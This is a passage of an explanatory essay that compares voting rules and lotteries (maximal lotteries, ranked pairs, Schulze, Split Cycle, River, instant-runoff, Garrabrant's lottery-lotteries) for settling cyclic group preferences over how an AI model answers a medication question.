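Suppose A's margin over B rises from 30 to 50 points and the other two margins stay the same. The weights for A, B and C change from 50, 20 and 30 to 50, 20 and 50. A's chance falls from 50 per cent to about 42 even though more people now support it, and C's rises from 30 per cent to about 42 without any gain in support. This happens because B is the only option that beats C. When A does better against B, naming B becomes riskier, so naming C becomes safer, which lowers A's chance because C beats A.

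Complete rankings can't produce margins of 50, 50 and 20. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three margins add up to at most 100 points, which is the total in the medication ballots. Margins of 50, 50 and 20 could still appear in data where different annotators judged each pair.

The oddity occurs with complete rankings too. Suppose 10 of the 25 voters who rank C first had originally ranked the options C, B, A, D. A would then beat B by only 10 points, and the lottery would give A a 62.5 per cent chance, B 25 and C 12.5. If those 10 voters now move A above B, the ballots become those of the earlier example, and A's chance drops to 50 per cent.

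Maximal lotteries are therefore not monotonic, whereas the even draw and the random-voter draw from the Smith set are. Extra support against C, the option that beats A, does help A, whose chance would rise to about 56 per cent if C's margin over it fell from 20 to 10. But a developer would struggle to explain to the 10 voters why moving A up their ballots made A less likely to win. This seems the most serious objection to using the lottery for a decision that people must accept as fair.

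### Small changes in who is counted

Using the margins doesn't remove the sudden jumps that affect the even draw. In the earlier version of the example with groups of 49, 26 and 25 voters, the maximal lottery gives A 50 per cent, B 2 per cent and C 48 per cent. If two voters then swap A and C in their rankings so that A becomes the Condorcet winner, C's chance falls from 48 per cent to zero.

Sampling error in the margins also affects the probabilities. If the 100 medication voters are a sample, the 95 per cent interval for C's support against A starts at 50.4 per cent. With support at that level and the other margins unchanged, B's chance would be 1 per cent instead of 20. A developer who reports a maximal lottery from survey data should also report how it varies across bootstrap resamples.

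In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in ranking language models. In their example, English speakers prefer Model 1 to Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 to Model 3, each by 60 points. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by 60 points, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 49 per cent of the pooled votes, Models 1 and 3 each get a little under half the probability, but at 51 per cent Model 1 gets all of it.

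They propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst expected margin over all plausible weightings of the groups. In this example, it gives Model 1 two thirds and Model 2 one third, so no rival can beat it by more than 20 points in either language. Model 1 alone would lose to Model 3 by 60 points among Spanish speakers. On votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' replies, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread it over four models, which raised the guaranteed win rate in the worst-served language group. The robust lottery no longer guarantees an expected margin of at least zero in the pooled population, so it suits a developer who cares more about the worst-served group than about the average.

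### How random the lotteries are

When Brandl and colleagues compared the two versions, they measured how often maximal lotteries leave anything to chance. They used impartial anonymous culture, a model in which every possible tally of ballots is equally likely, and generated 100,000 tallies for each combination of 5, 11 or 21 options and 5, 51 or 501 voters. The table shows how many options had a chance of winning under the margin-based lottery with 501 voters.

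| Options on the list | One option (no chance involved) | Three options | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

With 21 options, the margin-based lottery gave a chance to 2.87 of them on average, and the version that counts only wins gave a chance to 3.18. If coin flips decided every comparison, the wins-only version would give a chance to ten or eleven on average. Real votes should require even less randomness, because this model, like impartial culture, produces too few Condorcet winners. Random ballot, by contrast, gives a chance to every option that anyone ranks first.

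The number of options in a draw is a crude measure of randomness, since it is the same for an even draw among three options as for a draw in which one of the three has a 98 per cent chance. Brandl and colleagues also measured entropy, which on their scale is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for an even draw from the whole list. The medication lottery scores 0.74, and the even draw from A, B and C scores 0.79. In the simulations, the margin-based version had clearly lower entropy on average than the version that counts only wins, and the gap widened as the number of voters or options grew. The two versions almost always used the same options, so they differed mainly in the probabilities.

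### Reaching the lottery without a table

To choose once, the developer can list ten numbered slots, five for A, two for B and three for C, and run the public draw described earlier. For choices that recur, Brandl and Brandt propose a process that needs no rankings, no table of margins and no central organiser. It uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an option, and repeats the following steps:

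1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option they prefer. That option is the decision for the round.
2. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and returns both balls to the urn.
3. Occasionally, with a small fixed probability, someone draws one ball and gives it a random label instead.

The urn tends towards the maximal lottery because the labels gain and lose balls according to the margins. Suppose the medication urn contains 50 balls for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. A gains balls from B at a rate proportional to 20 × 30 and loses them to C at a rate proportional to 30 × 20, so the number of A balls stays level on average. If there are too many B balls, A gains from B faster than it loses to C. Without the random relabelling in step 3, every label except one would eventually disappear for good.

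Brandl and Brandt prove that, if the relabelling is rare enough and the urn large enough, the mix of balls and the record of decisions both stay close to a maximal lottery for nearly all rounds. The probability that a run strays from this falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The starting mix makes no difference in the long run, so the urn will adjust if voters join, leave or change their minds.

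How quickly this happens depends on the majorities. One simulation had 900 voters and three options, one of which was a Condorcet winner. From round 177 onwards, at least 90 per cent of the 50 balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had answered a question by round 177. Cycles are harder, and for an example with four options, three of them in a cycle, Brandl and Brandt used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds.

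They acknowledge that, over a limited number of rounds, the process may often choose poor options, including ones that everyone ranks below the same alternative. That is tolerable for a radio station that picks a new song every few minutes, one of the uses Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest for maximal lotteries. The process does not help a developer who has to choose a single default answer to the medication question.

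## Breaking the cycle by a fixed rule

A developer who needs one default answer to the medication question may not want to choose it at random. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the ballots are the same. Most fixed rules that voting theorists recommend for cycles build on Condorcet's idea that a large majority should override a small one.

### Three rules that choose A

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987. It goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. On the medication ballots it works as follows:

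1. B over C (50 points): accept.
2. A over B (30 points): accept.
3. C over A (20 points): skip, because the first two majorities already place A above C.
4. A, B and C over D (20 points each): accept.

The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, so the developer gives information and advises seeing a doctor. Four of the majorities tie at 20 points, but processing them in a different order would not change this ranking.

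Schulze's method, which the Habermas Machine (an AI system that drafts group statements) uses to choose among its drafts, compares options by their strongest chains of majority wins. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. A's strongest chain to B is its direct win, at 30 points, while B's strongest chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 20. A's chain to C runs through B and has a strength of 30, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 20. D has no chain to any other option, so A wins.

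*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes discarding the smallest majority in every cycle and treating each remaining majority as a defeat. The medication example has one cycle, and its smallest majority is C's win over A. Without it, A is the only undefeated option. The rule always leaves at least one option undefeated. If every option were defeated, some of those defeats would form a cycle, but the rule has already discarded the smallest majority in every cycle.

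With three options and no ties, all three rules choose the option with the smallest defeat, as Condorcet suggested. Apart from complications over ties, they also ignore options outside the Smith set, so they agree whenever that set has three members. For four-candidate elections, Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, recommends an easily explained version that chooses the option with the most wins and, if several tie, the one of those with the smallest defeat. A, B and C have two wins each, so this version chooses A, which has the smallest defeat.

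### The case for A

Sixty of the 100 voters prefer C to A, and they can fairly ask why the developer ignored them. Under these rules, the developer can reply that a larger majority prefers A to B, and a still larger one prefers B to C. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes this kind of reply. It calls an option immune if, for every rival that beats it, a chain of majorities leads from the option back to that rival, with each link at least as strong as the defeat. B isn't immune, because it loses to A by 30 and the weakest link in its only chain back to A has a margin of 20. C isn't immune either, because it loses to B by 50 and its chain back to B has the same weakest link. Only A is immune here, and every election has at least one immune option.

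A second argument concerns people who join the vote late. Suppose a rule chose B from A, B and C, and 21 more voters then arrived who ranked B first, A second and C third. A would now beat B by 65 to 56 and C by 61 to 60, making it the Condorcet winner. Any Condorcet-consistent rule would have to switch to A, so B would lose because 21 more people had ranked it first. Similarly, if a rule chose C, 31 newcomers with the ranking C, B, A would make B the Condorcet winner. If a rule chose A, no number of newcomers who ranked A first could make B or C the Condorcet winner.

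*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves a general version for three options. If a Condorcet-consistent rule never gives voters a reason to regret turning up, and copying the whole electorate several times over doesn't change its result, then it must choose an option whose worst defeat is as small as possible. This seems the best argument for choosing A over B or C. The 21 newcomers would also reduce B's chance to zero under any of the draws from the Smith set, but they would at least eliminate the chance of C, which they like least.

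Both arguments are vulnerable because they use opinions about B to decide between A and C. C's supporters can object that the group directly preferred C to A, 60 to 40, and that C would have won if B had never been on the list. Whether the chain through B adequately answers this objection depends on whether one sees the group as choosing from a whole list or settling a series of separate questions.

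### Where the rules part ways

With a Smith set of four or more, the rules can disagree. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, give an example with four options, relabelled here:

- Z beats W by 12
- W beats Y by 10
- X beats Y by 8
- Y beats Z by 6
- Z beats X by 4

The contest between W and X is closer than any of these and doesn't affect the result. Ranked pairs accepts the first three majorities, skips Y over Z, accepts Z over X, and so chooses Z. Schulze's method chooses X because X's chain to Z through Y has strength 6, while Z's strongest chain to X is its direct win, with strength 4. Split Cycle discards both Y over Z and Z over X, which leaves X and Z undefeated.

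Holliday and Pacuit object to results like Schulze's here, because X knocks out Z although more voters prefer Z to X. They would find that hard to explain to Z's supporters. They also want a rule to satisfy what they call stability for winners. If an option would win without a newcomer, and it beats the newcomer, it should still be among the winners when the newcomer is added. Of the three rules, only Split Cycle satisfies this. In simulations with seven candidates, more than half of the cases in which Schulze's method produced fewer winners than Split Cycle involved a violation of stability for winners. For ranked pairs, with six or seven candidates and random rankings, the figure was about 85 per cent.

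The price is that Split Cycle doesn't always give an answer. Holliday and Pacuit suggest drawing at random from the undefeated options or holding a runoff, in which different people may vote. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) shows that some such price is unavoidable for rules that use only the order of the margins by size. No rule of this kind can do all of the following:

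- always choose a Condorcet winner
- never choose a Condorcet loser
- never make a winning option lose because someone who ranks it first joins the vote
- produce only ties that one extra ballot could break

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method fail the third requirement, and Split Cycle fails the fourth. The choice between them matters little to a developer with a shortlist of three or four, but it does matter to one with twenty candidate replies.

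### Minimax and the return of refusal

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are 20 points for A, 30 for B, 50 for C and 20 for D (refusal), so A and D tie. If just one of the 60 people who rank refusal last ranked it first instead, D would lose each comparison by 59 to 41, or 18 points. Minimax would then choose D, even though D loses to every other option and A loses only once, because the rule ignores the number of defeats.

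*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) defends minimax and argues that such results don't matter. In its example with 11 voters, the minimax winner loses to each of its three rivals by a single vote. That choice is odd but not absurd, since the winner would beat all three if one voter moved it from last to first. In the medication example, A and D are equally close to being Condorcet winners by this measure, because 11 voters would have to change their minds in either case. But they would have to change their minds about only one comparison for A, compared with three for D.

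The simplest repair is to first delete every option outside the Smith set, as *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) describes. Minimax then compares defeats of 20, 30 and 50 points and chooses A.

### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to the next remaining option on each. On the full medication list, A goes out first because nobody ranks it first. C goes out next with 25 ballots, which pass to B because A is already out, and B beats D by 60 to 40. If the developer removes D before the count, its 40 ballots go to A. C still goes out, but its 25 ballots now pass to A, which beats B by 65 to 35.

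So whether the model gives information or asks questions first depends on whether refusal was on the list, although refusal loses to both. Refusal fits Holliday and Pacuit's definition of a spoiler, an option that loses to the would-be winner but causes a third option to win. They give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, in which 37 of 100 voters rank the Republican first and the Democrat second, 29 rank the Democrat first and the Progressive second, and 34 rank the Progressive first and the Democrat second. The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but is eliminated first, so the Progressive wins.

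Applying instant-runoff voting only to the Smith set solves both problems. Another hybrid, which Holliday calls Condorcet-IRV, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise runs an instant runoff on all the options. It would get Burlington right but still choose B for the medication question.

### An option that everyone ranks lower

Adding questionnaire E, which every voter ranks below B, produces a tie under two of the better rules, Schulze's method and Split Cycle. D (refusal) beats E by 30 points, E beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. This gives D a chain to A with a strength of 20, which equals A's direct win over D, so both rules choose A and D. If one of the 60 people who didn't rank D first now did so, Schulze's method would choose D alone.

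Ranked pairs still chooses A, because it accepts A over B and B over C before it reaches C over A. On other ballots, though, an option that everyone ranks below another can change its result, and the same is true of Schulze's method and Split Cycle. Döring and colleagues designed River to prevent this. River works like ranked pairs but also skips any majority against an option that already has an accepted majority against it. The accepted majorities then form a tree with the winner at the top, which makes it easy to find the chain that answers each complaint. Döring and colleagues prove that, with a suitable way of ordering tied margins, an option that everyone ranks below another can never change River's result. A developer who prefers one of the other three rules can delete such options beforehand, but a single dissenting voter is enough to keep an option from being deleted.

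### Sensitivity to small changes

Ranked pairs uses the order of the margins, and the maximal lottery uses their sizes. The table shows what happens as voters move one at a time from the group of 40, who want caution, to the group of 35, who want the model to ask questions first.

| Group sizes | A over B | B over C | C over A | Ranked pairs | Maximal lottery (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
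| 40, 35, 25 | 30 | 50 | 20 | A | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 39, 36, 25 | 28 | 50 | 22 | A | 50%, 22%, 28% |
| 38, 37, 25 | 26 | 50 | 24 | A | 50%, 24%, 26% |
| 37, 38, 25 | 24 | 50 | 26 | B | 50%, 26%, 24% |

The third voter to move changes the ranked-pairs result from A to B, because A's win over B becomes the smallest majority in the cycle. That voter changes the lottery's probabilities by only two points.

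This is a serious weakness if the 100 voters are a sample. The Smith set is {A, B, C} in about 97 per cent of bootstrap resamples, but ranked pairs chooses A in only about two thirds of the resamples and B in about a quarter. A developer who reports only that the rule chose A would hide how much less certain that choice is than the Smith set.

Ranked pairs is steadier than the lottery when a majority is close to reversing. In the earlier example with groups of 49, 26 and 25, two voters who swapped A and C raised A's chance under the lottery from 50 to 100 per cent. Ranked pairs chooses A both before and after the swap. In any three-option cycle, reversing the smallest majority leaves the ranked-pairs choice unchanged, because the option it had already chosen becomes the Condorcet winner.

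The fixed rules also respond better to extra support. In an earlier variation, 10 voters who moved A above B lowered A's chance under the maximal lottery from 62.5 to 50 per cent. The same change makes A the ranked-pairs winner instead of B. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Split Cycle and River are all monotonic, though instant-runoff voting isn't. Rivest and Shen recommend the lottery but accept that an election authority might reasonably prefer Schulze's method because it is monotonic.

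### Fixed rules or chance

The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson objected to random choice because the outcome then depends on something other than what the voters want. Rivest and Shen argue the opposite, because in a cycle any fixed rule can lose to some other method, but no method can beat the maximal lottery on average. They also think settling a cycle by an ingenious fixed rule is unfair to the losing options.

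Their own simulations weaken the case for choosing at random. They tested a fixed version of their method that chooses the option with the highest probability in the lottery, which is A for the medication question. It tied almost exactly with the lottery and did better than the lottery against the other fixed rules. It led Schulze's method by 0.14 points on average, while the lottery led by 0.01. In 99.5 per cent of the elections, Schulze's method chose an option that the lottery might have picked. The figure was 99.2 per cent for minimax, 73 per cent for instant-runoff voting and 55 per cent for plurality rule. Avoiding options that the lottery would never pick seems to matter much more than randomising among the others.

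Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt have a better argument for chance, which is that no fixed rule can satisfy the two consistency requirements that single out maximal lotteries. For example, we can remove D from the medication ballots and add a second group of 100 voters, of whom 34 rank A over C over B, 33 rank C over B over A, and 33 rank B over A over C. In the second group, A beats C by 34 points, C beats B by 34, and B beats A by 32, so ranked pairs chooses A, as it does in the first group. But in the combined group, B beats A by 101 to 99 and C by 108 to 92, so ranked pairs must choose B, even though it chooses A in each group separately. Maximal lotteries avoid this contradiction, which could arise when a developer polls two countries and then pools the results.

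Holliday and Pacuit leave probabilistic methods aside, but their argument for Split Cycle counts against an even draw, because they reject treating every three-option cycle as a three-way tie regardless of the margins. In their view, a cycle raises the margin that one option needs to defeat another, but only by enough to remove the contradiction. C's 20-point win over A is below that threshold and A's 30-point win over B is above it, so A should win. The argument has less force against the maximal lottery, which also uses the margins. Tideman mainly wanted to stop anyone gaining by adding near-copies of an option to the list, and ranked pairs can do this without a draw. Another practical advantage of ranked pairs is that if the developer's lawyers rule out A, the next option in the ranking, B, is also the one the method would choose from those that remain. Schulze's method doesn't guarantee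 this.

Fixed rules and random tie-breaking each rely on the other to some extent. In the three-voter cycle, all the margins are equal, so ranked pairs needs another rule to order the tied majorities. For his own method, Holliday suggests comparing the tied options' second-smallest defeats, then their third-smallest, and choosing at random if they are still tied.

For the medication question, a fixed rule seems preferable if the 100 voters are everyone entitled to decide and the developer announced the rule in advance. The losing side can check the reason for the result, and A is also the lottery's most likely result. The argument is much weaker if the voters are a small sample, since the sample can't reliably show which majority in the cycle is smallest. The developer should then collect more comparisons between A and B and between C and A, because the fixed rule's choice depends on which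 of those margins is larger.

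## Comparing a draw with a safe compromise

A list of options that contains a cycle may also contain a compromise that few people love but most accept. Suppose three equal groups of voters judge A (information and advice to see a doctor), B (questions first), C (information without advice) and a new behaviour, E, in which the model links to the medicine's official leaflet. (This E has nothing to do with the long questionnaire in earlier examples.)

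| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E | B | C |
| 2 | B | E | C | A |
| 3 | C | E | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so those behaviours still form a cycle. But two of the three groups also prefer E to each of A, B and C. E is therefore the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it, whether the rule is fixed or random.

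The rankings don't show how much each voter likes E. A voter who ranks E second may like it almost as much as their favourite or may find it barely better than their third choice. In the second case, the voter may prefer an even draw from A, B and C, which gives them a one-third chance of their favourite. Judging whether the draw serves voters better than E therefore requires an assumption about how voters compare lotteries.

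### Three ways of comparing lotteries

The most cautious assumption is stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another for a voter if, for every option x, it is at least as likely to produce something the voter likes at least as much as x. For group 1, an even draw between A and C dominates an even draw between B and C. But neither E nor the even draw from A, B and C dominates the other, because the draw is more likely to produce the group's first choice and E is more likely to produce something at least as good as its second choice. Neither dominates whenever a voter compares a sure option with a draw that could turn out better or worse.

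Expected utility requires more information, because each voter must give every option a number, called its utility. The voter then prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Brandt notes that one lottery stochastically dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every set of numbers that fits the voter's ranking. He also doubts that people can supply these numbers reliably, since they often don't know their own preferences over lotteries.

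Under pairwise comparison, a voter imagines drawing from both lotteries and prefers the one more likely to give the better result. The even draw gives every voter something better than E a third of the time and something worse the other two thirds, so every voter prefers E. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) interpret this as minimising regret, because the voter picks the lottery less likely to leave them wishing they had chosen the other.

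| Method | What it needs from each voter | E or the even draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | A ranking | Undecided |
| Expected utility | A number for each option | Depends on the numbers |
| Pairwise comparison | A ranking | Always E |

Pairwise comparison can rank any two lotteries, but its rankings can be circular. Suppose nine options are numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and consider an even draw from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first draw beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Under pairwise comparison, a voter who ranks the options consistently therefore has a cycle among these lotteries, much as a group of consistent voters can have a cycle among options.

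Pairwise comparison also ignores how much better or worse a result is. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, a voter ranks four options a, b, c and d from best to worst. An even draw between a and d ties with getting b for certain, no matter how bad d is, because the draw is equally likely to give a better or worse result than b.

### How risk aversion changes the comparison

Suppose that, on some scale of benefit, each voter's first choice is worth 100 to them, their third choice 10 and their last choice 0. The even draw is then worth an average of (100 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 36.7, to every group. A risk-neutral voter cares only about this average, so if E is worth 36, they narrowly prefer the draw.

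For a risk-averse voter, each extra point of benefit matters less than the one before. Taking the square root of each value is a simple way to represent this. The first, third and last choices then have utilities of 10, 3.2 and 0, which average 4.4. E has a utility of 6.0, so these voters prefer it.

If E is worth only 15, its utility falls to 3.9, and all the voters, even the risk-averse ones, prefer the draw. But E is still better than each voter's third choice and worse than their first, so no ranking has changed and every Condorcet-consistent rule still picks E.

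The next table shows how much a certain option must be worth to match the draw, for voters with increasing aversion to risk.

| Utility of a result | Certain value that matches the draw |
|---|---|
| Its value (risk-neutral) | 36.7 |
| Square root of its value | 19.2 |
| Cube root | 11.6 |
| Fourth root | 7.4 |

Since E ranks above a third choice worth 10, fourth-root voters always prefer E to the draw. Whether the other voters do depends on how much E is worth to them, which the ballot doesn't record.

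Of the three methods, only expected utility can represent these differences. Stochastic dominance and pairwise comparison use only the ranking, so they give the same result for a gambler and a very cautious person who rank the options in the same order.

### What maximal lotteries assume

Maximal lotteries, which weight options by the majority margins, are based on pairwise comparison. The expected margin of one lottery over another is the probability that it gives a voter the better result minus the probability that the other does, averaged over all voters. In the example, every voter has a 2/3 chance of preferring E to the result of the even draw and a 1/3 chance of preferring the result of the draw. E's expected margin over the draw is therefore 33.3 points, the same as its margin over each of A, B and C.

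It follows that if voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, no other lottery can be better than a maximal lottery for some voter and at least as good for the rest. Brandt points out that this also rules out any lottery that would be better for everyone whatever their utilities. But another lottery can still be better for everyone given their actual utilities, as happens when E is worth 15.

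A 2020 theorem shows how maximal lotteries escape Arrow's impossibility, but it also makes it difficult to replace pairwise comparison with expected utility while keeping the rest of the theory. As Brandt and colleagues note, the theorem covers a broad class of preferences over lotteries, including all those based on expected utility, and only pairwise comparison avoids the impossibility. This defence of maximal lotteries therefore cannot accommodate risk aversion.

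### The 101 Club

The objection predates most of this theory. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, Zeckhauser (1969) imagined a club that must choose one entertainment for all its members. Fifty members are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one prefers musicals. The football and ballet fans like a musical only slightly more than each other's favorite. The musical still beats both alternatives by 51 to 50. But if the club could also vote for a coin flip between football and ballet, the coin flip would beat the musical by 100 to 1.

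The club has no majority cycle, because its options lie on a line with the musical in the middle. The problem comes entirely from ignoring how strongly people feel.

Zeckhauser worked out when a draw between the extremes can defeat the compromise in a group of three, where one person favours each extreme and the third favours the middle. Suppose each person's best option has a utility of 100 and their worst a utility of 0. If the person on the left gives the middle option 70, they will accept a draw only if the left has more than a 70 per cent chance. If the person on the right gives it 60, they want more than a 60 per cent chance for the right, so no draw can satisfy both. If their utilities for the middle are 40 and 20 instead, any draw that gives the left between 40 and 80 per cent will win both votes. In general, no such draw defeats the compromise if the two utilities add up to more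 than 100.

These utilities already include each person's attitude to risk, because they are based on which gambles the person would accept. A developer could ask voters which gambles they would accept in place of E. A risk-neutral voter who values E at 36 would swap it for a gamble between their first and last choices if the chance of getting the first were above 36 per cent. A voter with square-root utility who also values E at 36 would want a chance above 60 per cent.

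Zeckhauser's condition gives some support to a compromise when people dread the other side's favourite. If football fans find ballet horrible, ballet fans find football horrible, and both find a musical merely dull, the musical deserves to win. His paper ends with a short poem recommending mostly risk-averse voters.

### Putting lotteries on the ballot

The obvious remedy is to add the even draw as an option. If E is worth 15, every group ranks the draw second, between its favourite and E. The draw then beats A, B, C and E, so it is the Condorcet winner.

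Unfortunately, someone can then propose a different draw. The table shows a series of proposals and what each is worth on average to each of the three groups, assuming the groups are risk-neutral.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 15 | 15 | 15 | – |
| Even draw from A, B and C | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | All three |
| A with probability 2/3, C with 1/3 | 66.7 | 3.3 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
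| C | 0 | 10 | 100 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 and 2 |

The votes end where they began. Zeckhauser showed that this problem is general. Suppose a lottery gives some probability to both X and Y, and a majority prefers X to Y. Moving Y's probability to X produces a lottery that the same majority prefers. Repeating this step eventually leads to a single option. So when a lottery defeats the best single option, some other proposal always defeats that lottery. (Ties create minor exceptions.)

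A developer can still put one draw on the ballot, and in this example the result would be better for everyone than E. But whoever decides which draws to list gains much the same power as whoever sets the order of votes in a cycle.

### Garrabrant's lottery-lotteries

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made a similar objection in 2022, with an example in which three people must choose a leader from among themselves. Whoever becomes leader gets a utility of 1, and the other two get 0. The fourth option is anarchy, which gives each of them a small positive utility below 1/3. Anarchy beats every candidate by two votes to one, so a maximal lottery always chooses it. Yet all three would prefer to pick a leader at random, which gives each an expected utility of 1/3.

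Garrabrant blames the Condorcet requirement for this rather than maximal lotteries, because the rankings would be the same if anarchy were almost as good as being leader. He proposes a weaker requirement for groups that know their members' utilities and can randomise. Under it, an option is guaranteed to win only if it beats every lottery, as well as every other option, in a majority vote.

His proposed method, maximal lottery-lotteries, first draws a lottery and then uses that lottery to draw an option. The method compares two lottery-lotteries by drawing one lottery from each and picking a random voter, who supports whichever lottery gives them the higher expected utility. A lottery-lottery is maximal if, against any rival, it wins this comparison at least as often as it loses. The first draw therefore works like an ordinary maximal lottery and avoids Zeckhauser's cycles.

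Always choosing the even draw fails in the leadership example, because two of the three voters would prefer a coin flip between themselves. The solution is to vary the first draw so that each candidate's chance in the selected lottery is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2/3, with the three chances always adding up to 1. If a rival lottery gives a voter utility x, that voter supports the selected lottery with probability at least 1 − 1.5x. The three voters' utilities under any rival add up to at most 1, so on average at least 1.5 of the three support the selected lottery. Overall, each candidate has a one-third chance of becoming leader.

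A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal objected that losing could be terrible. If the new leader might torture the losers, the commenter would prefer anarchy to a two-thirds chance of losing. This is a good objection to assuming that anarchy is the bad option, but it doesn't refute the example. Garrabrant's utilities already include attitudes to risk, so a voter who fears losing that much would give anarchy a utility above 1/3. The voters' rankings are the same whether that utility is above or below 1/3, which supports his view that rankings are not enough.

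The problem is harder if anarchy is worth 0.4 to everyone. All three voters then prefer it to an even draw, but any two of them prefer a coin flip between themselves, which is worth 0.5 to each. Anarchy therefore fails even Garrabrant's weaker requirement, and a maximal lottery-lottery must sometimes choose a leader. Choosing a leader gives the three an average utility of 1/3, so the overall average falls below 0.4. If the method treats the voters alike, each of them would be better off with anarchy for certain. This means Garrabrant's proposal can produce the kind of result he objects to in maximal lotteries. In the medication example, risk-neutral voters prefer E to the even draw if E is worth more than 36.7, but E is safe from deals between two groups only if it is worth more than 52.6.

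The method also remains majoritarian. If 51 per cent of voters rate one option at 1 and all the others at 0, that option wins, however much the other 49 per cent dislike it.

### Whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists

Garrabrant conjectured that every electorate has a maximal lottery-lottery but could not prove it in general. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, he proves it for any finite list of lotteries, such as all those whose probabilities are whole percentages. The proof treats the choice as a two-player game, as for ordinary maximal lotteries. With infinitely many lotteries, the standard proof fails because a tiny change in a lottery can abruptly change a voter's support. A voter fully supports whichever of two lotteries is even slightly better for them, but supports neither if the two are exactly equal.

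A fine grid of lotteries may be enough in practice. Garrabrant computed the solution for three voters and three candidates on two grids. The candidates' chances were 26.2, 41.5 and 32.3 per cent on one grid, and 26.3, 41.7 and 32.0 per cent on the other. This agreement is encouraging, but it is only one example.

Readers suggested several ways round the difficulty. One attempted a proof but withdrew it after finding counterexamples to one of its steps. Another found a weaker definition that always has a solution, but that definition requires a method to choose a unanimous favourite only half the time. A third sketched a proof for electorates whose utilities are spread smoothly, so that exact ties almost never occur.

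Political scientists have met the same difficulty in models where two candidates compete by offering policies. If the policies are lotteries and each candidate wants as many votes as possible, the game appears to be Garrabrant's, though their papers don't discuss lottery-lotteries. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition* (Duggan and Jackson, 2004) proves that such games have a solution if indifferent voters can break ties in whatever way the solution requires. It leaves open what happens when indifferent voters flip a fair coin, which corresponds to Garrabrant's definition.

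Other results concern candidates who care only about winning a majority. Duggan (2007), in *Equilibrium existence for zero-sum games and spatial models of elections*, proves that a solution exists with three voters, but a nine-voter example violates a key condition of his theorem. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, describe games of this kind that have no solution, because the most one side can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to. These games have different payoffs from Garrabrant's, so they don't disprove his conjecture, but they are a reason not to take it for granted.

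### Margins don't measure harm

In the original medication ballots, 40 of the 100 voters rank C (information without advice) below both A and B. These voters might find C a little brusque, or they might expect some users to stop a drug suddenly and end up in hospital. Their ballots are the same in either case, so C still beats A by 60 to 40, belongs to the Smith set, and has a one-third chance of being chosen under the even draw or a 30 per cent chance under the maximal lottery.

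Fixed rules also ignore whether an option is safe. Ranked pairs chooses A for these ballots because A has the smallest defeat. It would still choose A if A were the dangerous behaviour and people ranked the options in the same order.

Severe harm can also reverse the earlier argument against compromises. If each group's last choice is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the value of the even draw falls from 36.7 to about −297, so E, at 15, is much better. The rankings don't change, so Condorcet-consistent rules still choose E, which is now the right choice, although these rules can't account for how severe the harm is.

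Theorists can prove limits on how badly a rule performs by making assumptions about the voters. They commonly assume that voters and options are points in a space and that a voter's loss is their distance from the outcome. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) reports that, under this assumption, a Condorcet winner's total loss is at most three times the lowest possible, and that the same bound holds on average for a maximal lottery. The bound offers little assurance when harm is so uneven that distances describe it poorly. It also doesn't help when the people at risk are patients and the voters are annotators who will never use the model. A developer has to judge separately which options are too dangerous to include, and remove them before the vote.

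### One draw or many answers

So far, the draw has chosen one behaviour for everyone. If a model instead samples a behaviour each time it answers, the probabilities become shares of its answers. Under the even draw, about a third of answers would follow each of A, B and C. Brandt notes that how often a group repeats a decision affects whether randomness is acceptable.

Repetition makes risk aversion less important when good and bad results average out. Suppose E is worth 36 and a voter with square-root utility cares about their average benefit over 100 answers. With a single draw, the voter strongly prefers E, by an expected utility of 6.0 to 4.4. Over 100 separate draws, the average will usually be close to 36.7, and its expected utility is about 6.04, so the voter slightly prefers the draws.

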